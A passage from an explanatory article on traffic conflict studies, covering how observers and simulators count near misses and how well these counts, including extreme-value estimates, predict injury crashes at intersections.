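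The scale runs from about 20 to 30, with the dividing line at 26. The line leaves drivers some margin. In one of the manual's examples, a conflict between a car and a cyclist who had ridden through a red light scored 26 at a speed of 32 km/h and a time to accident of 1.1 seconds, although braking at only about 4 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. Because the score includes speed, it also partly reflects how bad the collision would have been. If both road users react at the same time, the observer scores each and keeps the lower score.

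The curve suits drivers, who brake in over 90 percent of their evasive manoeuvres. Cyclists more often swerve, and pedestrians can stop almost instantly or jump back. When a cyclist or pedestrian reacts first, their low speed also lowers the score, however fast the car was going. A sample table in the manual includes 14 conflicts between cyclists and motor vehicles. One reached level 26, seven reached at least 25, and all 14 reached at least 24. Åse Svensson, a Lund researcher, suggested lowering the line to 25 or 24 to compensate. Shbeeb suggested using the car's speed in every conflict with a pedestrian.

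### From serious conflicts to injury crashes

Process validity requires serious conflicts to begin in the same way as crashes. Christer Hydén, who led the Lund work, gave the technique its classic form in his 1987 doctoral thesis. According to Laureshyn and Várhelyi, the Lund group found that a serious conflict indicates a breakdown in the interaction between road users, like the one that precedes a crash. Svensson (1998) writes in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective* that in both cases the danger appears suddenly and the margins are smaller than anyone would knowingly accept. In a serious conflict, at least one person still reacts in time.

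Evidence of this kind is hard to collect because few crashes are filmed. Researchers have to reconstruct the rest, often with the help of witnesses and the people involved, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi warn of a great risk of bias. Even a close resemblance would not show how often drivers in such situations fail to react, and the crash-to-conflict ratio depends on that frequency in the causal model of Davis and colleagues.

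According to Svensson, Lund's studies found between 1,000 and 30,000 serious conflicts for every injury crash that the police record. Suppose an observer sees 15 serious conflicts in 30 hours, which is about 2,200 a year at twelve hours a day. The site would have about two injury crashes a year if there were 1,000 conflicts per crash, but only one in about 14 years if there were 30,000.

Some of that range reflects differences between manoeuvres, as in Kansas City, and between types of road. Lightburn (1984), in *The Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, found 125 conflicts per injury crash for vehicles turning right out of a side road, and 275 for urban T-junctions as a whole. Earlier researchers had found 2,000 at junctions on rural dual carriageways. The Lund manual calls the conversion's accuracy "reasonable" when it introduces the severity scale, but a page later it lists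 conversion as "not very accurate" among the method's limitations.

Serious conflicts are also becoming rarer. In 2000, Hydén and Várhelyi considered 30 hours of observation enough for a safety analysis of one site. By 2017, researchers found 75 to 80 hours barely enough, because roads in rich countries had become safer. The manual now recommends at least a week of observation in a European city.

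### Eight national teams in Malmö

By the early 1980s many countries had their own conflict techniques, with different definitions. In 1983 an international committee of conflict researchers invited eight teams to watch the same traffic in Malmö, in southern Sweden. They came from Austria, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) describes how up to 16 observers with synchronised watches stood at each of three intersections in turn, for 47.5 hours over nine days. The Swedish and Finnish teams estimated time to accident, the Canadians estimated post-encroachment time (PET), and most of the others judged how intense the evasive action was and how it ended. Afterwards a Dutch institute measured speeds and distances from video.

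Together the teams recorded 973 events, but four or more teams recorded only 111 of them. The British team listed 387 and the Swedish team 93. Some of this gap arose because several teams recorded minor events that they would normally ignore, but that can't explain all of it. Two of the 973 events were actual collisions, both slight, and the report's list of scores shows that the Austrian, German and American teams failed to record one of them.

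Grayson and colleagues concluded that observers differed mainly in which events they noticed, and largely agreed on severity once they had noticed one. A statistical analysis found a single severity scale that all eight teams shared, but it accounted for only 42 percent of the variance in their scores, and the correlations between pairs of teams ranged from 0.11 to 0.53. These figures count "not recorded" as a score, so they mix disagreement about detection with disagreement about severity, and disagreement about severity may well have been smaller.

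The researchers then compared the shared severity scale with the video measurements for 117 of the more serious events. Severity had a correlation of −0.46 with minimum TTC, so events with less time to spare tended to get higher ratings. Its correlation with PET was close to zero, and PET was unavailable for 43 of the events, mostly because one of the road users had stopped.

The observers' severity scores depended on more than minimum TTC. Every event with a high score had a low TTC, but some events with a low TTC got mild scores. Observers rated conflicts involving pedestrians as the most severe and those between cars as the least severe, which suggests that they considered injury as well as closeness. The Swedish and Canadian teams had strict rules, but the Swedish scores still followed measured TTC less closely than expected, and the Canadian scores followed PET less closely than expected.

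Later video work at Lund similarly found that many conflicts observers had classed as serious involved no collision course when measured precisely. The road users would have missed each other by a tiny gap. Laureshyn and Várhelyi say that observers have been "stretching" the formal definition. If so, the crash records validated the observers' judgement along with the written rule, and software that applies the rule literally would need its own validation.

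### How consistently trained observers score

Because so much depends on the observer, Lightburn had people grade filmed traffic events and later grade the same films again. The correlation between a person's first and second scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.91, and was 0.65 overall. Keeping only the best observers raised the correlation to as much as 0.88, and these people stayed reliable when tested again. A new recording form, which asked separately about the factors that experienced observers used to judge severity, raised overall consistency from 0.73 to 0.80 and agreement with expert scores from 0.66 to 0.76. When the observers moved from films to real streets, they reported fewer conflicts.

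Lightburn then sent selected observers to eight urban T-junctions. Rear-end conflicts were frequent but led to few reported injuries. With these left out, conflicts per vehicle had a rank correlation of 0.79 with injury crashes per vehicle, much better than the early American results. With only eight junctions, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Untrained judgement was less accurate. Risk ratings by driving instructors who visited the junctions had a correlation of 0.44 with crashes, and ratings based on maps and photographs tended to have a negative correlation.

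Observers of the Swedish technique train for one week, with lectures, video and practice in the street. Almqvist and Hydén (1994), in *Methods for Assessing Traffic Safety in Developing Countries*, gave the standard course to eight people in Cochabamba, Bolivia, most of them from the traffic police and the city's technical office. They had the trainees swap intersections, compared their results, and judged the group adequately reliable after the week. The skill fades without practice, so the manual calls for calibrating observers against each other from time to time. For before-and-after studies, it requires using the same observer both times and choosing someone who had no part in designing the treatment.

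### What the conflicts showed about the sites

The Malmö teams agreed more about intersections than about individual events. All eight recorded the most conflicts at Bergsgatan, which also had the most crashes. It averaged 10.0 crashes a year, compared with 4.2 at Djäknegatan, the only other site with a full crash record. Grayson and colleagues found this very encouraging and wrote that the conflict counts differed in about the same proportion as the crashes.

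That gives the Swedish team too much credit. It recorded 38 conflicts at Bergsgatan and 34 at Djäknegatan, but it watched Bergsgatan for two hours longer, so the rate at both was 2.3 an hour. The British counts differed by a factor of 2.2, much closer to the crash record. In any case, ranking two sites correctly is a weak test, since a measure with no validity would pass it half the time.

Six teams also wrote independent reports on what was wrong at each site, and the reports were very similar. At the two intersections without signals, the teams blamed vehicles crossing at right angles, and such crashes were the largest group there. At the third intersection, which had signals, they blamed left turns across oncoming traffic. Only 3 of the 15 crashes there were of that kind, while 7 of the 11 crashes between cars were rear-end collisions. But two of the left-turn crashes injured a cyclist,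 so the teams' diagnosis looks better if the aim is to prevent injuries.

Two years later, six teams repeated the exercise at Trautenfels, a rural intersection with signals in Austria, to see how the techniques compared in a very different setting. *The Trautenfels Study* (Kraay and van der Horst, 1985) reports the findings of the Dutch team, which used a new technique called DOCTOR that drew on the Malmö results. Observers estimated the risk of a collision from TTC or PET, estimated the risk of injury separately, and gave each conflict an overall rating from 1 to 5. In 26 hours they recorded 78 conflicts, 14 of them serious (rated 3 or higher).

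The Dutch team also tried to allow for exposure by estimating how often vehicles from two streams would meet within five seconds of each other:

encounters = hourly flow of stream 1 × hourly flow of stream 2 × hours × 5 ÷ 3,600

Vehicles crossing at right angles can meet only if somebody runs a red light, so the paper used a rough estimate of how many drivers do this. With that estimate, right-angle encounters had the highest number of serious conflicts per encounter, followed by left-turn and then rear-end encounters. The order was the same for injury crashes per encounter.

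This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it comes largely from the estimated numbers of encounters, which were roughly 55, 1,000 and 10,000. The team had seen 2, 3 and 2 serious conflicts of these types, and the previous year's records contained 2, 3 and 6 injury crashes. Dividing any two sets of counts this small by estimates that far apart will put them in the same order. Kraay and van der Horst themselves saw little point in a direct comparison with so little data.

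The raw counts are more informative. Rear-end collisions made up 25 of the 32 usable crashes but very few of the serious conflicts. Vehicles merging from the right-turn lanes produced 16 conflicts, 3 of them serious, and no crashes. Kraay and van der Horst concluded that merging caused friction more than danger. The ratio of crashes to conflicts had also differed enormously between manoeuvres in Kansas City, and here it still did after observers had graded each conflict for severity.

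### Pyramid or diamond

Hydén pictured traffic as a pyramid, with ordinary passages at the base, followed by slight conflicts, serious conflicts, crashes, and deaths at the tip. According to Finnish and American estimates cited by Svensson, an average driver makes an error every two minutes, has a near-accident once a month and an accident every seven and a half years, and would have a fatal accident every 2,000 years. If the pyramid always had the same shape, researchers could calculate the number of deaths by counting events at any level.

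Svensson tested this by recording mild interactions as well as serious ones. She studied cars and pedestrians on a collision course at three intersections, two with signals and one without, and scored each interaction by time to accident and speed. At every site, interactions were rare at both ends of the scale and most common somewhere in between. The distribution therefore looked more like a diamond than a pyramid, at least when it excluded passages with no collision course.

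The widest part of the diamond was at a different severity at each intersection. For cars going straight ahead at the intersection without signals, most interactions fell within a narrow band of fairly high severity. At the intersection with signals, they were spread over many levels and were milder overall. Svensson suggested that frequent interactions are a sign of danger above some level of severity and a sign of safety below it, perhaps because road users are noticing each other early and adjusting.

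If that is right, adding mild conflicts to a count to get a bigger sample could bias the results as well as add noise. A site where people constantly make small adjustments would look dangerous, and a treatment that encouraged these adjustments would appear to have failed.

In Svensson's results, the sites where interactions were mild and widely spread seemed to produce an occasional event with a high potential for injury. A concentration of fairly severe interactions, short of the most severe, seemed to protect against such events. Svensson's explanation is that regular moderate scares keep people alert. Three intersections are too few to establish this, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. But together the two suggestions mean that we can't treat the number of mild events or the number of fairly severe ones as a measure of danger without knowing the rest of the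 distribution.

### Ranking sites without predicting crashes

A large validation study could in principle settle which measures work, but injury crashes are now so rare that such a study is hard to do. Laureshyn, Johnsson and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration of a method to validate surrogate safety measures*, planned to compare conflicts with crashes in which a turning vehicle hit a cyclist or pedestrian. They collected five years of records from 50 similar Danish intersections and found seven such crashes. Statisticians recommend using data from at least 700 sites to recalibrate a crash model when crash rates are that low.

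Laureshyn and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards. A measure has absolute validity if it can be used to estimate the expected number of crashes, which an agency needs to compare the cost of a treatment with the injuries it prevents. It has relative validity if it shows whether safety has improved or worsened, even if it doesn't show by how much. Relative validity also covers comparisons between sites, and it doesn't require the crash-to-conflict ratio to be as stable. If one intersection has twice as many conflicts as another, it also has more expected crashes as long as its ratio is more than half the other's. The ranking can therefore be right even if the ratio varies somewhat, though in Kansas City it often varied by more than that.

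*A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety* (Johnsson, Laureshyn and D'Agostino, 2021) tested relative validity without using crash records from the sites. The study took earlier research on the safety of different kinds of bicycle infrastructure as the correct answer, measured conflicts at six intersections in northern Europe, and checked whether each measure led to the same conclusions as that research. Minimum TTC led to the same conclusions, but PET did not.

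This fits the Malmö result, where severity ratings followed TTC and had almost no relation to PET, and the conclusion of Johnsson's thesis that minimum TTC measures safety to at least some extent and PET less so. Johnsson had found in the larger European study that both measures are closely tied to the number of times road users meet, so exposure alone does not readily explain why only TTC passed. But six intersections are a small sample, and the test is only as reliable as the earlier research it is based on. Researchers can use it to reject a measure that contradicts well-established findings, but they have no such findings for a new street design, which is where an agency would most want a conflict study.

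## Conflicts counted in simulated traffic

Conflict studies on the street require observers to watch real traffic, so they can't help engineers choose between designs that haven't been built. Engineers already used traffic simulators to estimate how much delay a design would cause. In 2008 the Federal Highway Administration released the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), free software that counts the conflicts in simulated traffic.

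### How the software finds a conflict

An engineer draws the intersection in a simulator and enters the traffic volumes and signal timings. The simulator moves each vehicle by programmed rules for following, changing lanes and giving way, and records every vehicle's position about ten times a second. SSAM then projects the vehicles forward along their paths. It counts a conflict if two of them would collide within 1.5 seconds (the TTC threshold) and the post-encroachment time (PET) is no more than 5 seconds. It classifies each conflict as rear-end, lane-change or crossing, mostly by the angle between the vehicles.

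Counting conflicts in simulated traffic avoids disagreement between observers and lets engineers compare two designs under identical traffic. FHWA compared 11 pairs of designs this way, and most comparisons had no clear winner. In light traffic, a roundabout had 5 conflicts on average and an ordinary intersection with signals had 27. In heavy traffic, the roundabout had 134 and the intersection had 93, because the roundabout had more lane-change conflicts (96 versus 20), though fewer rear-end conflicts (30 versus 70). An engineer would need a crash-to-conflict ratio for each type of conflict to say which design is safer.

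### Eighty-three intersections in British Columbia

The main check of simulated conflicts against crashes covered 83 four-way intersections with traffic signals in British Columbia. The researchers simulated each site's morning peak hour five times in a program called VISSIM and took at least three years of crash data from insurance claims. The average site had 56.4 conflicts in the simulated hour and 38.2 crashes a year.

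Ranking the sites by conflicts and by crashes gave a correlation of 0.463, which is well above chance. The best-fitting curve was

expected crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419

with an R² of 0.41. R² here is the share of the variation between sites, beyond what chance would produce, that the formula accounts for.

FHWA puts the ratio at about 20,000 simulated conflicts per crash, but this figure is rough. If every hour of the year had as many conflicts as the morning peak, the averages would give a ratio of about 13,000. The curve implies that the ratio changes with the number of conflicts. It predicts 41 percent fewer crashes for a 31 percent fall in conflicts, whereas the simulation-based curve borrowed for the Bellevue trial predicted only 11 percent fewer.

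### Worse than a traffic count

The researchers also tested how well traffic volume alone predicts crashes. Ranking the 83 sites by average daily traffic gave a correlation of 0.788 with crashes. A formula using only the daily traffic on the major and minor roads had an R² of 0.68. FHWA notes that the conflict formula's R² of 0.41 is in line with published crash formulas for other sets of intersections, but comparing the two formulas at the same 83 sites is more informative.

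The simulator needs traffic volumes as an input, so any agency that can run SSAM already has the better predictor. Simulated conflicts could still be useful if they identified sites that are more dangerous than their traffic suggests. To test this, the researchers calculated how many crashes and conflicts would be normal for each site's traffic, then looked for sites well above normal. They found 20 such sites for crashes and 12 for conflicts, with only one site on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about three sites. When the researchers ranked all the sites by their departure from normal, the correlation between the crash and conflict rankings was 0.001 or 0.033, depending on the method.

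FHWA considers this test inconclusive. Crashes rose more and more steeply with traffic while simulated conflicts levelled off, which could have distorted both rankings.

The comparison between conflicts and volume was also unequal, because crashes happen at all hours and the conflicts came only from the morning peak. Daily traffic averaged 25 times the morning peak hour's traffic, but the ratio ranged from 20 to 51 across sites. Traffic direction also changes during the day, so a left turn that is busy in the evening may be nearly empty in the morning. FHWA got higher correlations after scaling each site's conflicts to its daily traffic, but did not report them because the correction was open to question.

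Simulating only morning traffic probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Morning and daily volumes had an R² of 0.73, or a correlation of about 0.85. If morning traffic is related to crashes only through its link with the whole day's traffic, ranking sites by morning traffic should give a correlation with crashes of roughly 0.85 × 0.788, or 0.67. Simulated conflicts had a correlation of 0.463, so the simulation seems to have lost some of the information in its input volumes.

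The researchers gave every site the same kind of drivers, with desired speeds of 50 to 65 km/h, and left out trucks, pedestrians and parked cars. The simulated sites therefore differed only in layout, traffic and signals. A blocked sightline or a habit of speeding at one intersection could raise the number of real crashes there without raising the simulated conflict count.

The full report concludes that the method shows promise but the validation results "are not definitive". The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a short summary published a month earlier, calls the method "a compelling new option".

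### Drivers who always give way

The simulation failed most clearly on crossing conflicts. Vehicles on crossing paths, such as one turning left into oncoming traffic, accounted for 19.9 percent of real crashes at the 83 sites but only 0.2 percent of simulated conflicts. The average site had 7.6 of these crashes a year and 0.1 of these simulated conflicts an hour, too few conflicts for the researchers to rank the sites.

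In VISSIM, the user sets the smallest gap in oncoming traffic that a turning driver will accept. At the default of 3 seconds, many vehicles drove through each other, because the program does not make collisions impossible. The researchers raised the gap to 5 seconds, plus half a second for each extra lane, and added more rules about who gives way. At one intersection, the extra rules cut these simulated crashes from 28 to 6 and crossing conflicts from 22 to 4.

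Real drivers have crossing crashes when they misjudge a gap, fail to see a vehicle or run a red light. A programmed driver that always waits for a 5-second gap never misjudges one, so the simulation lacks process validity for this type of crash, and running it longer would not help. In Kansas City, by contrast, crossing conflicts at signals were rare, but they did occur, and observers could have seen more of them by staying longer.

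The researchers excluded the remaining simulated crashes because most looked like faults in the program. Including them would have raised the share of crossing conflicts to only 1.7 percent. FHWA also later regretted the PET threshold, which may have discarded cases where a turning driver braked hard and waited for a later gap.

More cautious settings did not reliably produce fewer conflicts either. Raising the accepted gap from 4 to 5 seconds reduced total conflicts at only 46 percent of the sites. At one intersection tested with a 6-second gap, queues formed behind waiting cars, and other drivers changed lanes abruptly to get around them. *Field validation for surrogate safety assessment methodology (SSAM) using a multi-purpose micro-simulation* (2006), from the University of British Columbia, also found that conflict counts varied considerably with the settings, and reported unexplained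 abrupt lane changes.

### One intersection, four programs

The researchers modelled five American intersections in four simulators, with the same layouts, volumes and signal timings, to find out how much the choice of simulator mattered. The table gives the conflicts that FHWA mapped from one run of the morning peak in each simulator, and each intersection's real crash rate.

| Intersection | Vehicles per hour | Crashes per year | VISSIM | AIMSUN | Paramics | TEXAS |
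|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briarcliff and North Druid Hills, Atlanta area | 4,365 | 27.7 | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| Roswell and Abernathy, Atlanta area | 5,260 | 92 | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| Lafayette and Fulton, Grand Rapids | about 1,900 | 33 | 59 | 128 | 46 | 138 |
| Ryan and Davison, Detroit | 2,613 | 20.5 | 78 | 143 | 45 | 206 |
| Howe and Fair Oaks, Sacramento | 6,425 | 28.3 | 185 | 558 | 352 | 1,972 |

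At the first intersection, TEXAS produced 26 times as many conflicts as VISSIM. The averages over repeated runs were about as far apart, so chance does not explain the gap. The programs differ in how their drivers behave. Drivers in AIMSUN and Paramics react late, and 20 to 30 percent of their conflicts at this intersection involved braking harder than any vehicle did in police tests of emergency stops. TEXAS drivers try to avoid conflicts in advance, yet they had the most, which FHWA calls somewhat paradoxical.

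No single conversion factor would fix this, because TEXAS had 26 times as many conflicts as VISSIM at the first intersection but only 2.3 times as many in Grand Rapids. Removing simulated crashes, slow-moving vehicles and impossible braking from the data didn't fix it either. The averages at the first intersection became 48, 183, 114 and 813, which reversed the order of AIMSUN and Paramics.

A conflict count therefore depends on both the road and the program, so an engineer can't compare counts from different programs, just as one can't safely compare AI models' scores on artificial tests run with different set-ups. If a consultant studied the present intersection in TEXAS and the proposed one in VISSIM, almost any proposal would look like a huge improvement. Even a single program can change between versions, and the researchers upgraded VISSIM twice during the project, partly to stop vehicles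 from driving through each other when changing lanes. A fair comparison has to run both designs in the same version of the same program, with the same settings.

Using one program throughout makes the comparison consistent but not necessarily correct. All four programs counted more conflicts at the three busiest intersections than at the other two, so their results largely agreed on which sites were worst. But Grand Rapids, which had the fewest conflicts or within one of the fewest in every program, had the second-highest crash rate, at 33 a year. The first intersection had 27.7 a year with more than twice the traffic. Five sites in different states, with different crash records, aren't enough to be sure, but the results seem to have agreed mainly because all four programs responded to traffic volume.

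### Replacing the programmed drivers

Engineers can adjust a simulator's settings until its conflicts resemble those measured on real roads. *Calibration and validation of traffic microsimulation models for safety evaluation* (2015), also from the University of British Columbia, found that this improved the correlation between simulated and real conflicts. Settings adjusted at one location also generally worked better at another than the defaults did. But in both VISSIM and Paramics, there were major differences between where simulated and real conflicts occurred. The study concluded that neither program captured how conflicts arise, despite the good correlation.

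A more radical remedy replaces the rules with a model trained on recordings of real traffic. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England, using either drivers that followed standard rules or drivers controlled by a machine-learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They did not adjust either type of driver to the Leeds sites, since that would be impossible for a road not yet built. They simulated the morning peak hour five times for each site, then estimated yearly crashes by extrapolating from the closest near misses.

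The learned drivers behaved more like people. They varied their paths through the intersection, and their TTC values were distributed much more like those measured at real intersections. Police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year at the five sites, and Liu and colleagues counted a crash estimate as a success if it fell within the 95 percent confidence interval for the site's crash rate. Estimates from the learned drivers succeeded at all five sites, while the rule-following drivers produced no successful estimates, and at four sites the statistical method gave no valid estimate for them. A second set of standard rules did no better.

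This is an improvement over uncalibrated rules, but the test was easy to pass. The intervals were wide because there were so few crashes, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every site would also have passed at all five. A guess of one crash a year for every site would have been off by 0.53 on average, compared with 0.61 for the learned drivers. Such a guess requires some knowledge of local crash rates, though, while the simulation used no crash records. The simulation also correctly gave its highest estimate to the site with the most crashes.

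The estimates also depended heavily on how the runs were combined. When the researchers pooled the five runs for each site instead of averaging five separate estimates, the number of successes fell from five to three. At one intersection the estimate dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same. Both methods also treated every hour of the year as if it were the morning peak.

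The learned drivers sometimes crashed, so the researchers tried counting those crashes directly. One site had a single crash in five simulated hours and another had 27, which scale up to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year. The real rates were 0.67 and 2.67. Five hours is far too short to measure rates that low, but 27 crashes in that time is clearly wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model learned how people avoid collisions but not how they fail to avoid them.

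The Leeds study compared the learned drivers with programmed ones, but not with a formula based on traffic volume. SSAM did worse than such a formula in British Columbia, and the Leeds results don't show whether learned drivers would do better.

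## Estimating crashes from the most extreme near misses

Liu and colleagues estimated crashes at the Leeds intersections without crash records by using extreme value theory, a set of statistical methods that use the most extreme observations to estimate how often even more extreme events happen. Engineers use it to estimate how high the sea might rise once in a hundred years, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to rare failures of language models. Road safety researchers have used it since 1996, according to *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

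Hauer's equation requires a crash-to-conflict ratio estimated from past crashes, and in Kansas City that ratio varied a great deal between intersections. With extreme value theory, researchers can calculate a separate ratio for each site from how close its near misses came to being crashes.

### Extending the curve to zero

Researchers treat a crash as a conflict whose time-to-collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET) has reached zero. They measure how close the conflicts at a site came, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend the curve to zero and beyond. The part past zero gives the probability of a crash. (A PET below zero would mean that the second vehicle reached the spot before the first had left it.)

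There are two standard ways to do this. In the first, peaks over threshold, researchers keep every conflict closer than some threshold u and record how far below the threshold it fell. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a PET of 0.7 seconds is an excess of 1.3 seconds. For most kinds of data and a strict enough threshold, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

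The scale σ, in seconds, sets how quickly closer conflicts become rarer. The shape ξ determines how that rate changes further out in the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and every further tenth of a second cuts the number of conflicts by the same proportion. If ξ is positive, the number falls more slowly than that. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at an excess of σ/|ξ|, and the model allows no closer conflicts.

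A crash is an excess of at least u, so

P(conflict is a crash) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this ratio by the number of conflicts in a year gives the expected number of crashes. This is the same as Hauer's equation, except that the ratio is calculated without crash records.

The other way, block maxima, divides the observation time into equal blocks, such as quarter-hours, and keeps only the closest conflict in each. Researchers flip the sign of the PET so that the closest conflict has the largest value, z. Over many blocks, these largest values approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

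P(largest value ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is a typical value for the closest conflict in a block, and σ and ξ again describe the spread and the tail. A block contains a crash if its largest value is above zero, so

P(crash in a block) = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

and adding this up over all the blocks in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

A loose threshold lets in ordinary traffic, which may not follow the formula, while a strict one leaves too few conflicts to fit a curve. Yue and colleagues call the usual ways of choosing a threshold subjective, such as looking for the point where a plot becomes straight or taking the closest 10 or 12 percent of conflicts. Using blocks avoids this choice but wastes data, because if the two closest calls of the day happen in the same quarter-hour, only one counts. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches*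 applied both the threshold and block versions to PETs from 4,189 lane changes. Yue and colleagues report that such comparisons have found the threshold version more accurate.

### A small change in shape

Suppose an intersection has 1,000 conflicts a year with a PET below 2 seconds, and the scale is 0.5 seconds. With a shape of −0.2, the probability that a conflict is a crash is

(1 − 0.2 × 2 ÷ 0.5)^5 = 0.2^5 = 0.00032

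or about 0.03 percent. With a shape of −0.1 it is 0.6^10, or 0.6 percent, and with a shape of zero it is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent. The table shows what each shape implies for a year's conflicts.

| Shape | Conflicts with PET below 1 s | Conflicts with PET below 0.5 s | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 78 | 10 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 107 | 28 | 6 |
| 0 | 135 | 50 | 18 |

The crash estimates differ by a factor of nearly 60, but the numbers of conflicts below 1 second differ by less than a factor of two. An engineer who recorded only 100 conflicts would expect about 8, 11 or 14 of them to fall below 1 second, depending on the curve, and each of those numbers would vary by about 3 by chance. The curves separate clearly only where there is little or no data to distinguish them.

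The engineer would also have to estimate the scale, and an error in either the scale or the shape can hide an error in the other. A scale of 0.6 with a shape of −0.2 gives 132 conflicts a year below 1 second, almost the same number as a scale of 0.5 with a shape of zero. But it implies 4 crashes a year instead of 18.

For a true shape of −0.2, the standard error of the estimated shape is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of conflicts. With 100 conflicts, the standard error is 0.08, so −0.1 and −0.3 are both plausible estimates. At a scale of 0.5, a shape of −0.3 means that no PET can be shorter than a third of a second, which would make a crash impossible. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 1,600 conflicts, or more than a year and a half of continuous recording at this intersection.

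### Twelve intersections in Indiana

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the method on right-angle crashes (collisions between two vehicles going straight ahead on crossing roads) at traffic signals. Their longer report for the state of Indiana, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* (2004), gives the results for each site.

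The Kansas City team had given up on this type of crash because observers almost never saw the matching conflict. PET avoids this problem because it can be measured every time the signal changes, whether or not anyone was in danger. It is the time between the last vehicle from one road clearing the intersection and the first vehicle from the other road entering it. The 12 Indiana intersections in the final analysis each had between 31 and 327 PETs of 6 seconds or less in a single day of observation.

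Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed each intersection for eight hours. They measured the PETs by hand, frame by frame, because two automatic video systems made too many errors. They divided the footage into 15-minute blocks and kept the one, two or three shortest PETs in each, depending on how many the site had. The typical shortest PET varied during the day, so they let μ depend on how many short PETs occurred in each block and, at four sites, on traffic volume. They fitted the curves without crash records, then compared their estimates with the daytime right-angle crashes recorded from 1997 to 2000.

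| Site | PETs of 6 s or less | Shape (standard error) | Crashes recorded in four years | Crashes estimated | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97901 | 311 | 0.03 (0.11) | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| 87909 | 268 | −0.05 (0.12) | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 97903 | 327 | −0.11 (0.08) | 7 | 387.0 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 97905 | 106 | −0.45 (0.09) | 7 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87906 | 98 | −0.27 (0.09) | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
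| 97911 | 69 | −0.46 (0.13) | 4 | 0.0 | 0 to 253 |
| 87907 | 54 | −0.83 (0.20) | 3 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87915 | 116 | −0.17 (0.06) | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 87905 | 31 | −0.33 (0.20) | 1 | 0.0 | 0 to 291 |
| 87933 | 104 | −0.23 (0.09) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| 97920 | 79 | −0.35 (0.10) | 1 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87930 | 38 | −0.36 (0.23) | 0 | 0.0 | 0 to 112 |

The intervals contain the recorded number of crashes at nine of the 12 sites, but most are too wide to be useful. One runs from 0 to 657 crashes in four years. Such width is to be expected, because even the site with the most crashes averaged about one crash per 3,900 daytime quarter-hours, and Songchitruksa and Tarko were estimating the probability of a crash from 32 quarter-hours.

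At three sites the interval for estimated crashes is practically zero, although those sites had 11 crashes between them. The fitted shape parameter was strongly negative at these sites, so the fitted distribution ended well short of a crash. The wrong intervals were the narrow ones, which may look more precise than the others.

Songchitruksa and Tarko also checked whether their central estimate for each site fell within the 95 percent range of true crash rates consistent with its crash record. They report that seven of the 12 did. A strict count from the published figures gives five, because the other two sites had one crash each and an estimate of zero, just below the bottom of the range. As in Leeds, the test was lenient, since guessing the average of 4.8 crashes for every site would have fallen within the range at ten of them.

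Estimated and recorded crashes have a correlation of 0.93 when site 97903 is left out. The method estimated 387 crashes at that site, and there were 7. With it included, the correlation across all 12 sites is only about 0.22, while a simple count of the PETs of 6 seconds or less has a correlation with crashes of about 0.76. Extending the curve to zero therefore ranked the 12 sites less well than the simple count did. Without site 97903, it did better than the count, which then has a correlation of about 0.84.

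Site 97903 had long queues that backed up into the intersection, so vehicles often crept through just behind one another. This produced many very short PETs that involved little danger. Songchitruksa and Tarko tried to remove these by discarding PETs in which a vehicle had occupied the spot for an unusually long time, but the estimate was still far too high. At site 97905, they estimated zero crashes, but there were 7. It rained there during the afternoon peak, and PETs grew longer when heavier traffic should have made them shorter, perhaps because drivers were being careful. In an eight-hour sample, one wet afternoon can eliminate the very short PETs the estimate depends on.

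Another measure, the shortest PET expected in four years, was less erratic. Its correlation with recorded crashes was 0.63 across all 12 sites, including site 97903. It could help an agency choose sites to inspect, but it can't be converted into a number of crashes.

The simple counts also did well in a comparison with traffic volume, a test that the simulated conflicts in British Columbia had failed. At 16 Indiana intersections, adding the number of PETs of 6.5 seconds or less to a formula based on traffic volumes significantly improved its fit to the crash records. The number of short PETs therefore gave some information about danger beyond how busy the site was, though the formula was not tested on new sites. When Songchitruksa and Tarko divided the intersections into 61 smaller crossing zones, the improvement was no longer significant.

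Songchitruksa and Tarko simulated PETs for two of the sites to find out how much observation the method needs. They concluded in 2006 that three to six weeks of observation would produce intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash records. The 2004 report recommended recording an intersection for eight hours a day over 30 to 50 days, which is up to 400 hours of video. The researchers drew the simulated PETs from a generalized Pareto curve that they had adjusted to produce the recorded number of crashes. They therefore assumed that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. If they don't, longer observation will narrow the intervals without correcting the estimate.

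### Later comparisons with crash records

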